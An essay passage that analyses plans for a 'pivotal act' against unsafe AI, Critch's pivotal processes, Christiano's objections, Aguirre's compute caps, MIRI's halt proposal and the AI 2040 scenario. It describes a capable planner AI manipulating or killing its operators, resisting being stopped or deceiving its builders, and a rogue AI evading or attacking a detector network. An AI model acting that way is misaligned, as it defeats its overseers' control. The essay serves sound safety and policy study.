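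Ngo then suggested an AI that only writes plans. It would receive a hypothetical situation and a goal, and describe how to get from one to the other. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be somewhat safer, but thought the danger lay mostly in the planning itself. If someone gave the system the real world as its hypothetical situation, it would be a dangerous planner without any other change. A plan that works in a complicated world has to anticipate and get around obstacles, including people who want to change or stop the plan.

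Nate Soares of MIRI, the moderator, compared such a plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and corrects for mirrors. Its designers want it to do all this and still let them deflect it whenever they like.

Ngo thought training could perhaps produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in an AI designing nanotechnology, and that such an AI would have to think so little about killing its operators that it never completed the thought.

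The narrow plan depends on whether an AI could be good only at designing nanotechnology, without also being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. Yudkowsky raised the question himself and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default." He did not know how to build such an AI, and thought there were easier ways to get one that could design nanotechnology. When Ngo asked how this differed from predicting the shapes of proteins, Yudkowsky said the answer might be decisive for him. If the two problems were similar, people might be able to design nanotechnology safely with a successor to AlphaFold. He doubted that they were, but counted such a system among the more plausible miracles that might save humanity.

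With this concession, Yudkowsky's long defense of the strength objection becomes a version of the timing objection. The narrow inventor would take too long to develop, which makes B very large. He did not rule out a safe narrow inventor, and said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build almost any kind of mind they wanted. He worried about what people would build first, in the short time before somebody else destroyed the world.

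### What invention requires

A further conversation, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on Scientific Reasoning and Pivotal Acts*, covers why B might be so large. Yudkowsky distinguished "shallow" thinking, which recombines a huge number of memorised patterns, from "deep" thinking, which creates new concepts. Nanotechnology would require deep thinking, because an inventor would have to drop old assumptions, work out which questions to ask and find new ways to represent them, all in areas where nobody could generate a billion training examples. AlphaFold lacks the necessary concepts and cannot invent them. Yudkowsky asked why a system that could invent them would fail to notice that the world contains people, or that it contains the system itself.

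Ngo found this fairly persuasive but drew a different conclusion about timing. He argued that if invention is so hard, AGI is probably further away, and people will have longer to find clever uses for narrow systems. People can also fill the gaps where those systems fall short. In the timing condition, this would make G longer than Yudkowsky thinks, and human help would make B shorter.

Yudkowsky expected people to waste the extra time. He thought companies would use narrow AI wherever profits were easiest, and regulation would keep it from rapidly transforming industries such as housing and medicine. This is a good reason to doubt that the market would produce a pivotal act, but it applies less to a government programme like the one Turchin imagined, which would not need to make a profit.

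Ngo expected that mathematics, like Go, was something AI could master with shallow thinking. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science, but noted that AI had mastered Go and not mathematics. AI has since produced major results in mathematics, and Ngo was right that mathematical ability could come without a takeover of the world. But general models produced those results, and specialised provers did not reach them much earlier. This fits the objection that a general system would arrive first better than it fits the plan to use a narrow one.

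Yudkowsky also considered whether GPT-5, if it were GPT-3 with more layers and more training, would write correct scientific papers, and answered "still largely 'nope'". AI now does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so systems that grew out of language models have gone further than he expected. This does not settle whether shallow thinking is enough for science, because he had allowed that enough shallow learning might add up to something deep, and today's systems have had much more training of several kinds.

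### Acts that need less invention

Ngo had two pivotal acts in mind that did not involve nanotechnology. AI could help monitor every potential AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it could help produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to make important leaders slow AI development.

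Yudkowsky rejected both. He thought countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that milder monitoring would fail once the knowledge had spread. He also asked why people could not start on this plan now, since the AI contributed little to it. As for persuasion, he took "sufficiently compelling" arguments to mean superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst area in which to try to align an AI.

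His answer on persuasion is too quick. A demonstration that an AI can deceive its operators might frighten leaders because it is true and they can check it, which would require no special skill at manipulation. In his answer on monitoring, he assumes that politics will stay much as it was in 2021, while Ngo expected people to take AGI far more seriously once AI had created great wealth and scientific advances. But Ngo admitted that his ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific, and he preferred to discuss how minds work. They therefore spent little time on how much power it takes to stop AI development, although claim 4 depends on it.

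### Which claims are empirical

Most of the six claims are about matters of fact. Researchers can check the first by measuring how long competitors take to match each new system. The second is a prediction about how developers will behave, and their conduct so far is evidence for or against it. The third is an inference that holds only if no agreement or law could restrain developers for long enough.

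The fourth claim is partly about technology, such as how many factories can make advanced chips, and partly about what governments would accept. Arms control has sometimes worked and sometimes failed. In the conversation on scientific reasoning, Carl Shulman noted that the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements had provisions for verification and worked, while the biological weapons treaty had none. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would be as easy to control as nuclear weapons. He argued that uranium is not found in every country, whereas better software keeps reducing the hardware that AI needs. He also argued that AI, unlike a bomb, would keep making its owner richer until, at some unknown point, it destroyed the world.

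Researchers could partly test the fifth claim by training a system on difficult engineering problems and seeing whether it also becomes good at predicting and influencing people. Early evidence favoured Yudkowsky. The economist Robin Hanson had argued, against Yudkowsky, that AI would need separate training in many domains, but GPT-3 later turned out to be more general than even Yudkowsky had expected from such a simple design. Testing the claim well above human level is harder, because a failed test could be fatal.

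Critics often reply that progress will be gradual. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the path to superintelligence will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk. In the debate over *Contra Collier on IABIED*, another critic argued that MIRI's case needs some kind of radical discontinuity to be certain, though it might be plausible without one. But gradual progress is not enough for the narrow plan to work, because the abilities needed for a pivotal act also have to appear before the dangerous ones. Progress could be smooth and still produce the dangerous abilities first.

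The sixth claim depends on the values of B, D and G. Neither *AGI Ruin* nor MIRI's 2017 post estimates how long it would take to build a narrow system or carry out a pivotal act with it. Both focus on how soon general AI will arrive or spread, which is only one side of the inequality.

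## The case against relying on one decisive act

Rivals who learn that a developer plans to shut them down with a pivotal act might speed up their own work. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes this effect central to his case against such plans. The developer might therefore lose a race it would have won with a less threatening aim. This objection applies even if a limited system is strong enough for a pivotal act and on course to arrive first.

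### From danger to force

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch examines an argument he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to develop ways of destroying other groups' hardware, such as nanotechnology that targets GPUs.

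At least a dozen of these people were serious. Others were joking, but so ambiguously that Critch thought they might frighten anyone who believed them.

Critch accepts the first step. He also accepts the second, except that he would say "the world" allows other projects to continue, since the first group is not the only body that could stop them. He rejects the third step because a group that has AGI does not have to use it directly against its competitors. Long before it has AGI, the group will probably have developed other capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and these outsiders can help to bring in regulation.

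One commenter on the post agreed that advocating aggressive action is dangerous but denied that anyone was committing a fallacy. The commenter thought people who favour pivotal acts were simply much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions. This seems right, since the third step becomes much more plausible if no government will act in time. Critch shows that the argument needs this extra premise, but not that the premise is false.

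Critch does want humanity to be able to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, which would do less collateral damage than explosives. But he objects to AGI companies planning to build such weapons themselves. An attack on other people's property is dangerous enough when humans run it, and an AGI running it might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its builders do not understand.

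### Harm from the intention alone

Most of Critch's objections concern the years before anyone acts. A company planning to disable its competitors by hacking, physical sabotage, media campaigns or threats has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch predicts that other institutions would stop wanting to work with such a company, and that its own staff would start to distrust colleagues who questioned the plan. If the team members obtained a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, and might act rashly.

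*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds that a chief executive would also have reason to fear employees who are willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good. They might leave with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

Competitors would hear about the plan, if only because staff change jobs. They would then expect the leader to destroy their hardware, so coming second could mean losing everything they had built rather than just customers and prestige. Critch thinks their staff might even fear being physically harmed if the attack went wrong. Competitors would therefore accept greater risks to avoid coming second.

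A threatened rival can hurry, or it can strike first and delay the leader's plan by sabotaging the leader or persuading a government to seize the leader's computers. Either response can leave the leader too little time to finish before the rival catches up.

Suppose the leading developer needs 24 months to carry out its plan, 16 to build the narrow system and 8 to use it, and its nearest rival would have a superintelligence in month 30. The leader has six months to spare. In month 4 the rival learns of the plan and cuts its remaining 26 months by a third by buying more chips and skipping safety tests. It now finishes between months 21 and 22, more than two months before the leader can complete the act. Even a cut of a quarter would defeat the plan. The leader might respond by skipping tests of its own, and then whichever system came first would be less safe than if the rival had not felt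 threatened.

The short post *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* finds the same incentive in a simple two-player model. If the first friendly AI can immediately control all other AI development, a developer that expects its rival to race always does better by racing too, no matter how little it would lose by coming second.

### How much pressure the plan adds

Developers have strong reasons to race even when no rival plans a pivotal act. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind". He thought this fear would make any arms control agreement extremely unstable. If he is right, a company that gives up its plan for a pivotal act removes only one of its rivals' reasons to hurry.

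Rivals might not believe a company that says it has given up on a pivotal act. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that whoever first controls AGI will probably attempt one before AGI capable of full self-improvement spreads, even if the attempt is risky. A rival who shares this view will fear any developer with a large enough lead, whatever the developer announces.

Critch supports his argument with predictions and cites no company that adopted such a plan and suffered for it. In 2022 he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to endorse pivotal acts. So there is no direct evidence of how much an open commitment to one would intensify the race. The effect is probably largest on governments and cautious developers, which might otherwise be willing to wait.

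Another reply to Critch is that a developer's early attitude hardly matters. Once the developer had an aligned AGI, it would ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI would talk it out of a unilateral act if another course were better. Rivals could foresee this, so the developer's original intentions would not make them hurry.

This reply assumes that the AGI is aligned and that its owners take its advice, and rivals cannot check either in advance. It also does not apply to a developer with a narrow system, because an AI that can only break codes or design machines cannot advise its owners on whether to use force.

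Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has suggested a compromise in which nobody should build an organisation around a pivotal act, but anyone who finds themselves able to carry one out should do so. He reasons that unless they are decades ahead of the field, somebody else will soon have an AI that could kill everyone. This may be good advice for a developer already in that position, but if developers generally follow it, rivals will expect the leader to carry out a pivotal act, which brings back the fear that Critch describes.

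### A pivotal outcome from many institutions

Critch still thinks humanity needs to change course, and in his second post he distinguishes the outcome from the means of reaching it. A pivotal outcome is a state of the world that makes the future much safer. Critch calls it a pivotal act when one institution imposes that outcome, and a pivotal process when many institutions each contribute a part.

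Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters, several others might build them, and each state might install them on its own territory. Critch offers this only as an illustration and does not claim it would be enough to make humanity safe.

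He argues that a process is safer than an act because it can proceed in stages without changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier in some ways, since the institutions involved don't keep alarming everyone else or need developers who think like villains. He admits that it would involve a great many coordination problems, which humanity might fail to solve.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan and, if a world dictatorship controlled the drones, what would keep it friendly to its citizens. Yudkowsky said he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank that such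 plans are scary, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less scary until Critch described it in similar detail.

This is a fair demand, and Critch's post does not meet it. But sharing the work among governments could reduce the danger even if some coercion remained, because each government could refuse to let the others use the network on its territory. The drawback is that a government could also refuse to shut down a dangerous project of its own.

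### Could the immune system work?

Other readers tried to work out how the network could detect a rogue AI without being hacked. One, whose career was in hardware and software systems, thought the machinery could be made fairly secure. Many computers would inspect internet traffic, and each could send an isolated supervising machine only alerts in a fixed format and a regular signal to show that it hadn't crashed. People would review every alert before the system acted.

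The harder problem is deciding what counts as a rogue AI. One reader doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any recognisable behaviour. Another commenter laid out four possibilities for a detector. An imprecise detector would soon shut down every computer if it acted readily, or miss a real rogue AI if it hesitated. A precise detector that nobody updates would have to recognise new kinds of AI without correction. Regular updates would solve that problem, but a rogue AI could then attack the people and systems that supply them.

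Mistakes would have serious consequences. The engineer believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on chemical explosives, so using one could amount to firing a missile. If the suspected AI were in China or Russia and the emitters were in the United States, the system might have to attack a foreign country.

A pivotal act that depended on monitoring would have the same difficulties, since one company would find it no easier than many governments to recognise an unsafe AI. Destroying all advanced chips, whatever they were being used for, would avoid this problem but be far more destructive.

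### Bensinger's defence of discussing pivotal acts

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous. In his reply to Critch, he said people should look for acts that were less destructive and easier to align than melting GPUs, and should choose a process if one turned out to be the most promising option.

He did not limit the search to processes at the start, partly because he expected that some fairly local and discrete step would be necessary. He also worried that plans with many participants would be harder to check for flaws, because the extra layers could hide the step that was supposed to save the world. Committees might then delay a project that would otherwise have succeeded.

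Bensinger also pointed out that a rule against pivotal acts might make one company less likely to cause a disaster while making a disaster from some other source more likely. Similarly, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators blocked some tests. This reduced the risk of harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. He expected careful projects to already be much slower than careless ones, so any unnecessary step would leave them even less time for alignment.

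His argument against stigma does not require pivotal acts to be likely. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one. If nobody can discuss the subject respectably, a team that has to carry one out will improvise at the last minute, without the decades of criticism it could have had. This is a good reason to study pivotal acts openly, but not for a company to adopt one as its goal, which is what Critch mainly objects to.

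Another commenter thought the concept of a pivotal act distorts the discussion by leading people to look for single dramatic events and overlook smaller measures, such as one with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Many such measures together might change the course of events. Bensinger answered that a pivotal act is more like a key for a particular lock, and that if the lock needs that key, it doesn't matter how often gradual change works elsewhere.

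The commenter gave pivotal acts planned as such about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave about the same chance that a process would be what saves the future, if anything does. He suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's approach seriously while stating its own low estimate of that approach's chances.

### AI that helps before it is decisive

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questions whether any single step has to be decisive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He says aligned AI could reduce the danger from unaligned AI by speeding up alignment research, producing convincing demonstrations of the risk, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. For example, if aligned systems are already doing the most profitable work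 and have found the easiest security flaws, a new unaligned AI has less to exploit.

The first argument depends on the order in which abilities appear. Christiano expects AI to suggest ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks, it should also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. People could check its results, he argues, because in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one.

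Yudkowsky argued that people could not verify an AI's proposals for a pivotal act, including its work on alignment. Christiano considers this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, though he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. His own account also allows for failure, because an AI that helped with alignment would also speed up work on more powerful systems. Alignment researchers would benefit only if their work sped up at least as much, and he grants that faster research does not guarantee a solution.

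If Christiano is right, it matters much less whether a narrow system could finish a pivotal act before a rival built a superintelligence. A narrow tool that found security flaws or tested other models would be useful even if it stopped nobody from building one, and many such tools might together provide more time. Different developers could build them, and rivals would have no reason to fear them as they would a weapon. But under Yudkowsky's assumptions, these tools could still fall short, because one unsafe superintelligence would be enough to undo their benefits.

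Christiano also objects to the power that many pivotal acts would require. A company able to restrict everyone's access to powerful computers by force could use the same force to impose a new world order. States would correctly see such a company as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a covert world takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. This objection extends Critch's argument about rival companies to states with armies. Turchin and his colleagues had also feared how states would react.

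A narrow system strong enough to stop all AI development would give its owner a great deal of power, even if it had only that one ability. Rivals might find it less threatening than a general system, since its owner could do less with it, but they would need some way to verify the limit. Yudkowsky's proposal to upload researchers does not involve attacking anyone, so Critch's objection to force does not apply directly, but a government still might not want to wait and see what the uploads decided to do.

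### When defence would be enough

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that the case for a pre-emptive pivotal act using nanotechnology assumes that attack is easier than defence. If people could develop reliable defences against hostile nanomachines just as easily, it would make at least as much sense to build those defences as to strike first.

In a comment on Critch's first post, one reader used similar reasoning to question the second step of the argument Critch had criticised. The reader suggested that a safe AI might protect people even while other projects continued, by producing vaccines, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements. They later admitted a major limitation, that less cautious projects might overtake the safe one because safety work takes time and money.

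Sotala pointed out that defence is often harder than attack, because an attacker has to succeed only once. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* therefore compares attack and defence separately for each kind of threat. This seems sensible, since people could have a good defence against engineered viruses and still be unable to withstand hostile nanotechnology.

### Whether institutions would respond

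Critch's alternative depends on governments and other outsiders acting once they have seen good evidence. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favour pivotal acts usually imagine a world in which most organisations do not share their worry about extinction. Telling them that the United Nations should handle the problem does not help if they cannot make the United Nations care.

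In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Critch's post, Yudkowsky challenged him to get gain-of-function research banned first. This research can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and Yudkowsky thought banning it would be vastly simpler than achieving an emergency shutdown system for AI. Another reader had already made the same comparison, adding that the danger of a plague is easier to understand than the danger of AI and that much less money depends on gain-of-function research. There had been frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulation, but there was still no ban. About a year later, this reader conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities than the comparison had suggested.

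Christiano shares much of this pessimism. He thinks a policy of not building powerful AI would be difficult and would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. But he still thinks the odds of governments restricting AI are much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances. He argues that someone would have to be extremely confident about the details of how governments work to prefer a takeover by a company, and he does not think Yudkowsky knows enough about those details to justify such confidence.

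One commenter on Critch's first post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned, almost all-powerful AI in a basement would need no political support, and someone with unlimited political power would need no new technology. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other.

This is a problem for plans that use narrow AI, because the safest version of such a plan also needs the most cooperation from governments. The commenter recommends making an AI as weak as possible while still able to do its job, since weaker systems are easier to align and test, but a weaker system leaves more of the work to its owners. Turchin's state could supply some of the necessary political power itself, while a company with a theorem prover would have to persuade others to supply it.

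The same commenter thought preparation could make persuasion easier. A shock such as a pandemic or a startling new AI can change politicians' priorities, though it does not make them wiser. Someone who had met the regulators, built vaccine factories and designed emergency trials before COVID-19 would have found it much easier to get rapid approval. AI policy could benefit from similar groundwork, even if nobody can predict when a shock will come.

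### A political problem or a technical one

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (Otto, 2023) lists three possible ways to protect people from an unsafe AI built by somebody else: a pivotal act by an aligned AI, lasting regulation, or defences strong enough to withstand unaligned systems. Regulation seemed the best option to Otto because the leading laboratories did not appear to be planning a pivotal act, and Otto expected attack to beat defence.

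In the comments, a reader, dr_s, went further and called the idea of a pivotal act "borderline insanity". dr_s imagined a conversation in which a laboratory admits that it does not know what its AGI will do to stop the others and trusts the AGI to choose well. Two readers replied that this got the idea backwards, because people propose a minimal pivotal act to give the AI a specific job without trusting its judgement about everything. One of them added that supporters often look for acts that need only a narrow superintelligence, such as one that designs nanotechnology.

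dr_s replied that a narrow system would leave its owners to work out the details of the act, which would probably be horribly complicated. But the main objection was that a pivotal act tries to turn a political problem into a technical one. A rule against building AGI restricts people's freedom. Either most people agree to it and enforce it on the rest, or a minority with overwhelming power forces it on everyone. A pivotal act does the second, and so dr_s regards any system built for it as a weapon, even if it kills nobody. People do not like others to point weapons at them, however good the stated reason.

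This objection is strongest against acts that destroy other people's hardware and weaker against acts that change what people are able to do, such as enhancing human intelligence or finding an alignment method that everyone wants to use. Acts of the second kind could be pivotal without forcing anyone to stop developing AI, but they have to work quickly because other developers can continue in the meantime.

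The two also disagreed about what would happen if pivotal acts became the main approach to AI safety. dr_s expected the race to intensify, because everyone would know they had only one chance and nobody would trust the winner to stop at the promised act once it held all the AI power in the world. The other reader thought most of the people involved might cooperate, which would leave mainly a race between them and those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. dr_s answered that the existing race already seemed to be driven by developers' belief that if they did not get there first, someone else would and would surely make a mess of it.

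The answer probably depends on who would control the system. If developers agree only that someone should carry out a pivotal act, each still has a reason to make sure it is the one that does. If they agree on a single system under joint control, none needs to fear that another will use it against them alone. dr_s saw the second case as simply regulation, with nanobots as the police, and warned that using them against a country outside the agreement would be an act of war. The other reader pointed out that regulation strict enough to stop people from training AI across many home computers would also be quite authoritarian, and dr_s agreed that all the options were bad.

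## The case for halting general AI and keeping narrow tools

Some people accept that a general system would overtake a narrow one, and conclude that governments should agree to delay the general system. In the timing condition, B + D < G, they would lengthen G for everyone instead of asking one developer to shorten B or D. In the earlier example, the builders needed 24 months to build a narrow system and 12 to use it, but a rival had a superintelligence in month 30. A ten-year halt starting today would push the rival back to month 150. The builders could then take three times as long to build and use their system, 108 months, and still finish three and a half years before the rival.

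Narrow tools might not need to carry out a pivotal act during a halt, since the halt stops people from building a superintelligence while it lasts. But the danger returns when the halt ends, so anyone who proposes one also needs a plan for using the time.

### Aguirre's gates

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls on governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and on developers to build tools instead. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. His chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes four ways a race to AGI could end. An agreement or outside force could stop it, one side could build AGI and stop the others, the racers could destroy each other's ability to continue, or several could build superintelligence at about the same time.

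Building AGI and then stopping everyone else from doing so amounts to a pivotal act. Aguirre expects an attempt to lead to war, because nuclear-armed governments that saw a rival nearing such power would try to seize or destroy the rival's technology. He therefore wants governments to agree to stop the race.

Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system acts with little supervision, a general one handles a wide range of tasks and can learn new ones, and an intelligent one performs at the level of human experts. Expert performance is a higher standard than the one Genewein and colleagues use, which is the median human. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow, and GPT-4 is general but neither very autonomous nor, by Aguirre's standard, very intelligent.

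Aguirre's proposal would bar systems that combine all three properties. It would still allow narrow systems, "oracles" that answer questions but do not act, general systems at roughly human level, and combinations of these under close human control. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. He argues that we already have physicists and biologists, so we need better instruments for them rather than replacements. He admits that some cures would take longer to find.

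He would enforce the distinction partly through liability. The makers of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even without proof of fault, and grossly negligent executives could face criminal penalties. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety.

### The limits in figures

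Aguirre also proposes limits on computing power, which he measures in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Some limits apply to the total computation that goes into a system, mostly during training, and others to how fast it runs.

| Rule | Total computation | Running speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report the system | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Developers can claim ordinary liability because the system is small | at most 10^26 FLOP | at most 10^19 FLOP per second |
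| Nobody may build or run the system | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^20 FLOP per second |

When Aguirre wrote, leading models had taken about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to train, so the cap left room for training runs 10 to 100 times larger. The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would hold lengthy reasoning to about human speed. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, would have needed about that much to solve a set of puzzles as quickly as competent people. A model of that time needed only 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person.

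He thinks governments could enforce these limits because so few companies make advanced chips. ASML builds the machines that etch them, and TSMC manufactures most of them. Chips can carry security features like those that lock a stolen phone. A regulator could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, or allow it to connect only to approved chips. The regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to coded messages, since no signal travels faster than light.

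In Aguirre's example, the United States would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year it would require registration and chip controls. It would then negotiate with China and other chip-making countries to set up an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to raise or lower the limits.

### MIRI's change of plan

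MIRI had long hoped that somebody would use aligned AI to stop the spread of unsafe AI. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it had changed course in 2023 and now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had previously thought an AI-based solution more promising, despite little progress in alignment research, because such an agreement seemed so hard to reach and enforce.

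MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. First, it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Its own research programme from 2017 had largely failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Second, it had become more hopeful about politics. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, and a US Senate forum opened with a question to participants about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

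MIRI still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed with the new priorities. She expected more from technical research that could persuade laboratories and government advisers than from major regulation within three years.

MIRI's proposal doesn't specify what people should do during the halt. Soares suggested that researchers work on whole-brain emulation or on improving human intelligence instead of building AGI from scratch. He thought that regulators would struggle to tell when AGI had become safe to build, and that these alternatives carry much lower risks and have clearer signs of success. He and Yudkowsky believed that people should leave alignment to enhanced humans rather than attempt it at their present level of intelligence. This resembles Yudkowsky's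 earlier plan to upload fifty researchers, but the researchers would not have to race anyone because an agreement would give them time.

A reader of the update thought MIRI was giving up on alignment too early. The reader estimated that only 10 or 20 people had tried original approaches and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest. Einstein then made rapid progress by dropping that belief. If alignment could advance as suddenly, a shorter halt might be enough.

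### Four ways governments could respond

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, develop the halt further for MIRI's technical governance team and compare it with three alternatives. Because there is too little political support for a halt now, they mainly ask governments to build an "Off Switch" first, meaning the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments stop dangerous AI work whenever they decided to. After using it, governments would deal with any immediate emergency, pause for months or years, and then set up a moratorium that could last for decades.

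In the second scenario, a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In a Light-Touch world, companies continue much as they do today. In the last scenario, Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to attack it.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
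|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. The halt rates best partly because they assume governments manage to enforce it, and they list the difficulty of enforcement separately.

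The halt also leaves the most room for narrow AI, since it applies to "frontier" and "dangerous" activities and most narrow tools involve neither. A Light-Touch government would permit narrow tools too, but would do nothing to stop general systems from overtaking them. The National Project would use superintelligence to end rival projects, so it would have little need for a narrow system. Under a threat of sabotage, a tool for predicting protein shapes would probably be safe, but a narrow military system might not be.

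### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a shorter delay in much more detail. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had become known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might escape human control. The group recommends the new scenario, which it calls Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would also force laboratories to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries.

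Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the agreement would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries do not trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if each tries to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the power use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. The countries then move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

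The plan allows general AI as well as narrow tools. In the early 2030s, companies train more powerful general systems, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. They stop in the mid-2030s, when the systems are about as capable as the greatest human experts. Those systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Around 2040, if people are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give the systems control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

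In the terms used here, Plan A delays superintelligence but not AGI. A narrow tool would have ten more years before a superintelligence arrived, but it would have to compete with general systems that could do most of the same work.

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Treaties break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A country might also secretly train a dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. The AI Futures Project thinks the country would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. Finally, better chips and algorithms might eventually make it possible to train a dangerous system on a computer the size of a university's, and then inspectors couldn't be sure of finding every project.

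*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half an agreement. The plan explains how each country could see the other's computing power, and destroy it if it accepted losing its own, but has almost nothing on how the two would make decisions. This gap is serious because two governments that distrust each other would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China in the way the plan requires. The reader expected that if politicians did come to believe in superintelligence, they would take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands.

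Others worry that slowing AI down would be needless. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if AI was going to produce only some useful inventions, a slowdown would delay them without preventing any disaster. Alexander accepts that the plan makes sense only if very powerful AI is close.

### How long a halt could last

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that refraining from building AGI only postpones the deadline, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Aguirre agrees that these improvements would weaken his caps. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general AI, after five years 10^27 FLOP would do what had required about 10^29. To hold capabilities constant, the international agency would have to lower the cap to about 10^25 FLOP, which is less than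 Aguirre's estimate for training GPT-4.

Aguirre would let the agency do this. He also accepts that limits on computation might eventually become useless, and that governments would then have to regulate systems by their risks or capabilities. He thinks the time gained would still leave people much better prepared.

Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium is consistent with his objection, because a moratorium would bind everyone, not only the leading developers. But by his own argument, it would have to stop progress in algorithms as well as hardware, and inspectors cannot detect new algorithms by looking for the power lines that supply data centers.

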